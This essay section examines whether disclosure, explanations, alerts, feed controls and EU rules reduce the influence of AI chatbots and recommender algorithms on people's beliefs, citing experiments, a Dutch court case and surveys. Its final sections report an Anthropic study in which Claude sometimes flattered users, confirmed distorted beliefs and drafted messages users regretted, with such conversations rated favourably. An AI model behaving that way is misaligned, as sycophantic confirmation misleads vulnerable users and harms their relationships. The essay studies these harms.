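If opacity damages people's beliefs, making the systems more open should reduce the damage. Researchers have tried labelling AI-written messages, warning people about slanted search results, explaining AI advice and giving users more say over their feeds. European law now requires some of these measures. The measures differ greatly in what people can learn from them or do with them.

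### Labels on AI-written messages

The simplest disclosure is a label that identifies text as machine-written. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each person read one message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

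The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed support by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95 per cent interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it probably removed no more than about a fifth of the effect. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed it, so disbelief does not explain why the label made so little difference. Only older participants responded noticeably less to the AI label than to the human one.

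Other studies have found that labels matter more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after reading, which is a better test of influence.

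Ignoring the label may also have been reasonable, since the researchers had removed the errors. Readers most needed to know that each message gave only one side, and they could not learn that from the author's name.

### Warnings about slanted search results

In an older experiment, Epstein and colleagues disclosed the slant itself. Shortly before Britain's 2015 election, 3,600 people, mostly Americans, researched David Cameron and Ed Miliband on a mock search engine. Two groups saw the 15 pages favouring one candidate first and the 15 favouring the other last. A neutral group saw the two kinds alternate.

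The researchers randomly split the participants equally among three versions. The first had no alert, the second had a banner at the top naming the candidate the ranking favoured, and the third had the same banner plus a mark beside each result showing which candidate it supported.

| | No alert | Banner | Banner and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the number choosing the favoured candidate | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
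| Gap between the two slanted groups on an 11-point scale | 2.71 | 1.70 | 0.75 |
| Participants who mentioned the bias | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |

The more detailed alert reduced the increase in votes by nearly two-thirds. All three versions showed the same results in the same order, so the differences are due to the alerts. This is the clearest evidence that hiding a slant can increase its influence.

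It seems to have worked largely by changing what people read. Participants who saw the marks spent more time on lower-ranked pages, especially from the sixteenth result onward, where the list switched to the other candidate. They could reach the other side of the argument in a few clicks. A feed has no such list, so the same banner above the voter's posts on rent control would leave her with nowhere obvious to look for the other side.

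A warning this prominent may also have annoyed some people into leaning against the favoured candidate, or led them to guess what the researchers expected. More people moved away from that candidate with the detailed alert than with no alert. On average, though, opinions came closer to those of the neutral group, which is what an accurate correction should do.

The awareness figures are clearly too low, because everyone in the last two versions had a banner about bias on the screen, yet fewer than a quarter mentioned it. The researchers asked only indirectly. The other search experiments did the same, so their awareness figures are best read as minimums too.

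These alerts worked better than the warnings in the co-writing studies, probably because they were more specific. Epstein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on vaccination searches, in which general warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless clear factual information accompanied them. But specific alerts take more work. Four people had to rate every page in advance, and it would be harder to decide which posts favour rent control than which pages favour Cameron. Alternating the results removed the effect completely, without requiring readers to correct for anything.

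### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether the explanations chatbots usually add to their answers help people catch mistakes. It involved 308 people and a fictional chatbot called Theta. The questions were hard and had two possible answers, for example whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it gave an explanation, and whether it gave links to sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

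| What Theta showed | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether or not it was right. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent of the time for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. The sources in this experiment were also mostly accurate, which is not always true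 of a chatbot's links.

Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent, but 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted the answer. For example, one of Theta's answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers can catch this kind of mistake more easily because they don't need outside knowledge to see it.

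*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more recent experiment, found much the same pattern. Explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overruled wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Theta's explanations gave arguments for its answers but did not describe how the system had arrived at them, so they did not make the system less opaque. If the voter's chatbot adds three paragraphs of reasons to a misleading claim about rent caps, she has more text to endorse but may be less able to judge the claim.

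### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people engage with explanations instead of just receiving them. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, listed the ingredients it had recognised and estimated how much carbohydrate each swap would cut. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate. Participants could have spotted the omission by comparing its list with the photograph.

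When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away picked the right ingredient to remove 8 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people who worked on the same meals without AI.

The researchers also tested three designs known as cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgements. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. With these designs, people were right 27 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, up from 8 per cent, but they would still have done better on those meals without the AI.

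Across all meals, the designs did not improve results over ordinary explanations. People found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with the designs, 56 per cent with ordinary explanations and 42 per cent without AI. They also rated the designs as more complex. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from them, at least in choosing the best replacement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, cautions that too much disruption can add to mental load and make people perform worse.

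These results suggest that having information on the screen is not enough. If the voter wrote down her view of rent control and her reasons for it before asking the chatbot, she could more easily tell which of her later reasons came from the chatbot, even if she learned nothing about how it works.

### Feeds built from what people say they want

Another approach gives users some control over what the system selects. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated each tweet without knowing which feed it came from and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

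Twitter's algorithm picked tweets that were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed, and it left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Users liked its selection slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Time spent there is therefore a poor sign that people want the political posts they see.

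Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A feed based on the voter's stated wishes could therefore hide the case for rent control more thoroughly than one based on her clicks. The simulation drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them from the engagement algorithm, so polite posts by opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without cutting out the other side.

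Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) curated feeds that resembled an engagement-based ranking even less than a random order did. Their feeds kept a similar amount of material from across the political divide, and the participants said they wanted diverse views. People may think more about balance when they put together a whole feed than when they react to tweets one at a time.

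How people tell a system what they want also affects whether they like the resulting feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their interests 48 per cent of the time and the baseline feed 29 per cent of the time. A different group set structured controls by hand and showed no reliable preference for the resulting feed. Adding more controls to a settings page may therefore achieve very little.

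Researchers found that X's "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them (Stanford University, 2026). They built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by the values a user states, but warn that it could echo personal tastes.

Companies have begun to use stated preferences too. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, then trains a model to predict how all viewers would answer. When Meta's earlier methods identified a video as a true interest, they were right 48.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for the new model. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and engagement by 5.2 per cent. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes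 another survey-based signal, which predicts whether people will come back the next day.

Reels users may well get videos they like better as a result. But they cannot see or correct what the model has concluded about them, and the question is about interest, not whether a video is accurate or complete. A feed can follow people's stated wishes more closely and still be just as opaque. These trials measured satisfaction, engagement or the content of feeds, so they cannot show whether more control leads people to beliefs they would endorse if they knew how the system worked.

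### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must name the most important criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them at any time, through a control that is easy to reach from where the ranking appears.

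Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. Article 25 forbids interfaces that manipulate users or make it harder for them to choose freely. Such interfaces are often called dark patterns.

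If the voter lived in the EU, she could read in a platform's terms that predicted replies affect the order of posts in her feed. She would not learn whether this had tilted her feed against rent control, because platforms do not have to report which side of an issue their ranking favours. Approved researchers could find this out, because the Act gives them access to some platform data.

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and bans certain kinds of influence. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four things are true:

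1. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Act's preamble, the ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, which fits the finding that open persuasion by chatbots works about as well as covert persuasion. The ban also avoids some of the difficulty of proving intent, because a technique's effect is enough to break it.

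However, it would rarely help the voter, because the Act covers decisions and harm, and a distorted belief does not count until someone acts on it. Even if a deceptive chatbot changed how she voted, it would be hard to show that her vote caused significant harm. A regulator would have a stronger case if an experiment showed that the system had changed the decisions of a large group.

The AI Act also requires labels on some AI-generated content. If the results of Gallegos and colleagues hold more widely, these labels will inform people about authorship without making the content much less persuasive.

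### Bits of Freedom against Meta

The best test so far of the rules on user control was a private lawsuit. Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta did not display it prominently, and the apps returned to the profiled feed after a user closed them. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. Bits of Freedom then sued Meta in Amsterdam, shortly before the Dutch election of 29 October.

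Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reports that the group objected partly to opacity, arguing that public debate suffers when people cannot be sure which posts they are seeing and why. But the remedy it won concerned users' control over their feeds. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember a user's choice of a feed without profiling and to make that option directly accessible in the parts of the apps where it was hard to reach.

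*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Choosing the other feed requires a deliberate act, so the platform cannot treat moving to another section of the app as a decision to switch back. Making people choose again every time leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy, which the court treated as part of the freedom to gather information. This matters particularly before an election.

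Meta got more time and reported that it had made the changes on 6 January 2026, more than two months after the election. About 4 per cent of users had to wait until at least mid-March because of technical problems. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) left the order in place and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance at €100,000 a day. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

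The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled mainly on urgency and penalties, because Meta had withdrawn its objection to the finding that it broke the Digital Services Act and said it would contest that finding in separate proceedings. The court also rejected a complaint that Instagram's small downward arrow was too obscure, because people commonly recognise it as the sign for a menu. In May 2026, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, where the case was still pending at the end of July. A victory for Meta could end the changes, which apply only in the Netherlands.

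The European Commission, the main enforcer of the Act against the largest platforms, has not issued design rules for these controls. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the Commission sought outside experts to find out, among other things, how often people switch to a feed without profiling. In July 2026, it reached a preliminary view that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations.

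Good figures on this are therefore scarce. In the 2023 experiment on X, roughly a quarter of the participants already used the chronological feed, but they were not a representative sample and X made the choice fairly easy. A low figure for Facebook before 2026 would be hard to interpret, because people might have liked the profiled feed, not known about the alternative, or grown tired of selecting it.

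Switching also doesn't necessarily improve people's beliefs. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on people's attitudes in either the Meta trial or the X experiment. The case for Article 38 is stronger if we value people's control over their own inquiries, whatever they end up believing.

### Which kind of openness helps

Telling people that a system is selecting or writing material does little on its own to reduce the material's influence. Participants in the X experiment knew their feed was algorithmic and still shifted to the right. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, readers believed the AI label but were no less persuaded. Disclosure can still correct a basic mistake, such as the belief that a feed contains everything people posted. People who believe this have no reason to look elsewhere.

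Knowing the selection rule helps more if people can work out from it which side the evidence is slanted towards. The banner in the search experiment named the favoured candidate and cut the increase in votes by more than 40 per cent. In the calculation with ten reports, one sentence about the slant had a similar benefit. A list of ranking parameters is much less useful to an ordinary reader. The voter could know that replies count ten times as much as likes without knowing whether this favours landlords or tenants.

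The best-supported measure is to show people what the system left out or pushed down. The marks beside the search results reduced the slant's effect further than the banner alone by leading people to the other side. Links to sources helped people reject wrong answers, and in the conspiracy experiments, rebuttals of a chatbot's false claims reversed the chatbot's effect. In each case people received better evidence about the subject as well as information about the system. The better evidence explains why the measure works, but it also makes it hard to credit openness alone.

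Knowing how a system works internally is useful mostly to experts. *Critical Engagement* describes a hypothetical doctor who disagrees with an AI's choice of treatment, learns that the recommendation rested partly on the patient's ethnicity, and discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked. She can use the explanation because she has the training to check it, provided it accurately reflects what the model did. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study had a much simpler explanation and mostly failed to use it. The voter would gain more if auditors examined the system and published what they found about its slant.

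The power to change a system is valuable even if it doesn't change people's beliefs, because people have more autonomy when they can direct their own inquiries. But the voter can use that power well only if she knows what her options are. If she asks for posts she likes, she may stop seeing the arguments she most needs to hear. A better control would show her strong posts that her feed had ranked low and mark which side each one supports, as the detailed search alerts did.

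## Surveys of users and records of real use

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, in 2013. They first asked each person to imagine that a friend had shared a public story and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five thought it would. These 25 did not know that software selected posts, and if they missed one, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. The researchers later showed participants what their feeds had left out and asked which posts they would have liked to see.

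Most of the 15 who knew about the selection worked it out themselves. Twelve noticed that they saw much more of some friends than of others, and seven reasoned that there was too much material for one feed. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook gave them figures on how many people each post reached. But people who had used Facebook for longer, or whose feeds left out more, were no more likely to know.

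### Facebook users see what they had missed

Eslami and colleagues built a tool called FeedVis that showed each participant everything their friends had posted over a week or less, next to only the posts that had reached their feed. Fifteen of the 25 participants who had not known that their feed left posts out were very surprised by how much was missing. Eleven found out that they had been wrong about some of their friends. Seven of them had thought that these friends never posted. Some participants had assumed that a friend was hiding posts from them because the two were not close enough.

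These people resemble Farah, in Brown's fictional example, who misread her feed because she had to guess why the posts were there. They noticed that a friend was silent, did not know that software was the cause, and blamed the friend without anyone persuading them to. Knowing that Facebook hid some posts would have given them good reason to doubt this conclusion, so opacity probably contributed to the mistake.

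Participants gave up these beliefs about their friends when they saw the missing posts, but many came to approve of the filter. At first, 19 of the 40 were dissatisfied or angry, including some who had already known about it. FeedVis then showed them ten posts from their feed and ten hidden ones, and let them move posts between the two groups. On average, they moved three to four of the 20 posts (17 per cent). Many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings and other exchanges between friends that did not concern the participant. By the end, 21 participants had come to appreciate the filter.

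Users were less happy with the filter's choice of friends than with its choice of posts. When they sorted their friends by how often they wanted to see them, they moved 43 per cent of these friends to a different category. The two judgments can differ because a man may feel strongly that he should see more of his brother without missing any particular post his brother wrote.

Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up e-mail. Twenty-one said they now tried to influence what Facebook showed them, for example by sorting posts by date or by liking a friend's posts to keep seeing them. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with their feed as before. One felt "less snubbed" when her posts got no response, because she knew many friends had never seen them. Six were less satisfied, and one woman had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

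This is a small case of informed endorsement, but the study had no comparison group and relied on participants' descriptions of their own behaviour. Participants also mainly judged posts from friends and family. The voter might accept a feed that hides birthday greetings but object to one that hides the best arguments for rent control.

### What people say they know

More people probably know about feed algorithms now. *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that 85 per cent of internet users said they were aware that algorithms tailor content online, up from 81 per cent in 2023. This is far more than the 15 out of 40 in Illinois, but the two figures measure different things. Eslami and colleagues asked what would happen to Sarah's story, a question that did not reveal the answer. People asked directly whether they know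 about algorithms can learn from the question that algorithms exist, and some may say yes to avoid seeming naive.

Users who know that software selects posts may also know little about how it selects them. Kirlik, Karahalios and colleagues (2016), in *First I 'like' it, then I hide it*, identified ten "folk theories" that Facebook users held about how the feed worked. Some of Eslami and colleagues' participants had acted on such theories, for example by commenting on their own posts because they thought that posts with more comments would reach more people. They may have been right, but Facebook gave them no clear way to check. A wrong theory can mislead people, as it did the reader of the ten reports who corrected for a slant that did not exist.

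People may now have fewer chances to learn about feeds from experience. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of adult social media users actively post, share or comment, down from 61 per cent in 2024, although a change in method makes the trend uncertain. In the Facebook study, everyone who knew about the filter posted at least occasionally and had tried to adjust their feed. If that pattern still holds, people who only scroll depend more on someone else to tell them that their feed is filtered.

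In the same survey of 7,533 adults, 89 per cent were confident online and 72 per cent were confident that they could judge whether information was accurate. Ofcom also tested whether social media users could spot a fake profile. Those aged 25 to 34 did worst of any age group, with 17 per cent misjudging it, although they are very active online. A slanted feed is harder to recognise than a fake profile because some of the evidence is missing from the screen.

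### How people check chatbot answers

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys news audiences every year. Its 2026 report covered 48 markets and found that 54 per cent of people got news from social media and video networks, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Ten per cent used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier.

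Among the report's respondents who use chatbots for news, regular checking of sources is fairly common, at least by their own account. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that 42 per cent of chatbot users always or often click through to the original news sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gives a figure of only 4 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for search engines and 17 per cent for social media, but the 4 per cent is a share of all respondents, most of whom do not use chatbots for news. If 10 per cent of people use them and 42 per cent of those click through always or often, that makes about 4 per cent of everyone.

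People who click through also seem to have good reasons. The Decoder reports that 44 per cent of chatbot users who clicked did so to verify facts and 43 per cent to check the source, far higher shares than among users of search engines or social media. But the links show only what the chatbot drew on, so opening them all would not reveal the studies it left out.

These figures are also self-reported. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a separate survey in six countries, warns that its results depend on people's understanding and recall. People may not remember how often they clicked, or may not realise that the summary above their search results came from an AI system. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link, but they were answering quiz questions in a single session, so the result does not show that chatbot users overstate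 how often they open links.

People may also be wrong about how they would react to AI-written text. ISPreview (2026) reports that in Ofcom's 2026 survey, 57 per cent of adults who had heard of AI said they would trust an AI-written news story less than a human-written one. Yet when Gallegos and colleagues labelled policy messages as AI-written, the messages remained about as persuasive. People may distrust AI in general and still find a particular argument convincing. In the Ofcom survey, 75 per cent of online adults read AI-generated search summaries at least sometimes.

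### Young people who ask AI for advice

News is only a small part of what people ask chatbots about. In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a study based on online surveys of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82 per cent had used AI to look up information, 68 per cent to get advice and 33 per cent as a companion. Daily use ranged from about 20 per cent in the United States, Canada and Britain to almost 40 per cent in Brazil.

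The two-thirds figure counts young people who have asked AI for advice, whether once or every night, and the advice could be about which shoes to buy or whether to leave home. It doesn't measure whether they followed the advice or also asked a parent, so we can't conclude from it that they let AI make up their minds. A teenager who asks a chatbot, a teacher and two friends about a university course may be governing her beliefs very well.

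Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers warn that they cannot tell whether one caused the other, in which direction, or whether something else explains both. The same problem would arise if a survey found that heavy chatbot users were less sure of their own opinions. They might have lost confidence by relying on chatbots, or they might have turned to chatbots because they lacked it.

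### What office workers report about their own thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people whose jobs mainly involve handling information) who used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week. The participants described 936 occasions when they had used AI at work and answered questions about when they had thought critically and how much effort it took.

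Workers with more confidence in the AI tended to think less critically about its output, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). Those with more confidence in their own skills did more to verify and refine it. PPC Land's *Study reveals complex shift in workplace critical thinking due to AI tools* (2025) adds that these workers felt this took more effort.

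Microsoft Research, which conducted the survey with Carnegie Mellon University, says the results suggest that people may review AI output less critically when they consider a task low-stakes, and more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. This is a sensible way to divide attention, as long as people judge the stakes correctly. But the voter may skip the check because she feels that little depends on her single vote, and thousands of other voters may do the same.

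The survey also relies on the kind of self-knowledge that people often lacked in the laboratory. Someone who accepts a flawed summary without noticing the flaw cannot report the lapse, and may remember reading carefully. Even accurate answers would not show why a worker checks less. She might do so because she cannot see how the tool works, because she has grown dependent on it, or because it is usually right, and the link between confidence and checking would look the same in each case.

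### How Anthropic looked for distorted beliefs

Usage records avoid errors of memory because they contain what people typed. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the company was studying its own product.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might pressure her into putting economic needs above the environment when she does not hold that view. Or it might draft a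 public comment that misstates her position.

The part of the definition about beliefs concerns whether they are accurate, not whether they are the person's own. If the voter reasoned carefully for herself but was wrong about rents, she would still count as partly disempowered. The part about values is closer to reflective endorsement, but it is rarely possible to tell someone's real values from a conversation. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly looked for the potential for distortion, which they rated from none to severe.

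| Level | Potential to distort beliefs | Potential to distort value judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Claude flatters the user or leaves a minor error uncorrected. | The user occasionally asks what Claude thinks about values but keeps the final say. |
| Moderate | Claude supports questionable beliefs, fails to challenge misperceptions or gives biased information. | The user regularly lets Claude decide what is right or wrong. |
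| Severe | Claude confirms delusions or gives fabricated information. | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude. |

The ratings for beliefs depend mainly on what Claude writes. The ratings for value judgments depend mainly on how much of the judgment the user leaves to Claude, which comes close to belief offloading. Neither rating depends on whether the user knows how Claude works, so a high rating can indicate a bad answer or a dependent user, but it cannot show that opacity was the cause.

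One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since two people picking levels at random would come that close 62.5 per cent of the time. A severe case that the model rated as moderate also counts as a success, so the figures for severe cases are less certain.

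### How often severe cases occurred

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions were less common, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

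The risk varied by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. The rate was about 5 per cent for both society and culture and health, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. An average across all conversations therefore understates the risk for people who mainly ask about relationships.

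These figures count conversations, not people. At the average rate, someone who started five conversations a day, or about 1,800 a year, would have one or two with severe potential to distort their beliefs. But the cases are probably concentrated among fewer people, because distortion was more likely when users were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

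Claude seldom distorted beliefs by making things up. More often, it agreed too readily or was too precise about things it could not know. The most common subject was what was going on in another person's mind. Most of these users sought confirmation and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. This pattern resembles the spiral in Chandra and colleagues' model.

The method would be less likely to catch a one-sided answer, because the rating model would have to detect what was missing. Such an answer counts as biased under the rating scheme, so the reported rates may be too low for the kind of influence that matters most to the voter.

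Anthropic also had an interest in low figures, and it used its own models to rate its own chatbot. A model that too readily confirms that someone's partner is a narcissist may also fail to flag such a reply. The comparison with human ratings reduces this worry, and the study includes results unflattering to the company. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was new models, a change in who gave feedback or users' greater willingness to confide in Claude. They published their rating instructions, which other companies could apply to their own records, but outsiders cannot check the original conversations.

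### What users liked and what they regretted

Users can give Claude a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgments or actions. This could be a problem if developers train chatbots on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers, using 360 invented prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did little to raise or lower the share of harmful replies.

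A thumbs up shows that a user liked a conversation, but she might no longer accept its conclusions if she learned how the chatbot reached them. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief. Such conversations also received more thumbs up than average in the feedback records.

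In another 0.018 per cent, users had taken actions that did not seem to fit their values. Many had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These conversations received fewer thumbs up than average, as expected, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify them. Both percentages are probably too low, since people who later regret something do not always return to the conversation to say so.

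The users who regretted their messages come closer than anyone else in these records to disowning something a chatbot wrote for them. But they knew from the start that Claude wrote the words. Many of the messages also led to quarrels or rejection, and a user whose message won her partner back might have gone on thinking of it as her own.
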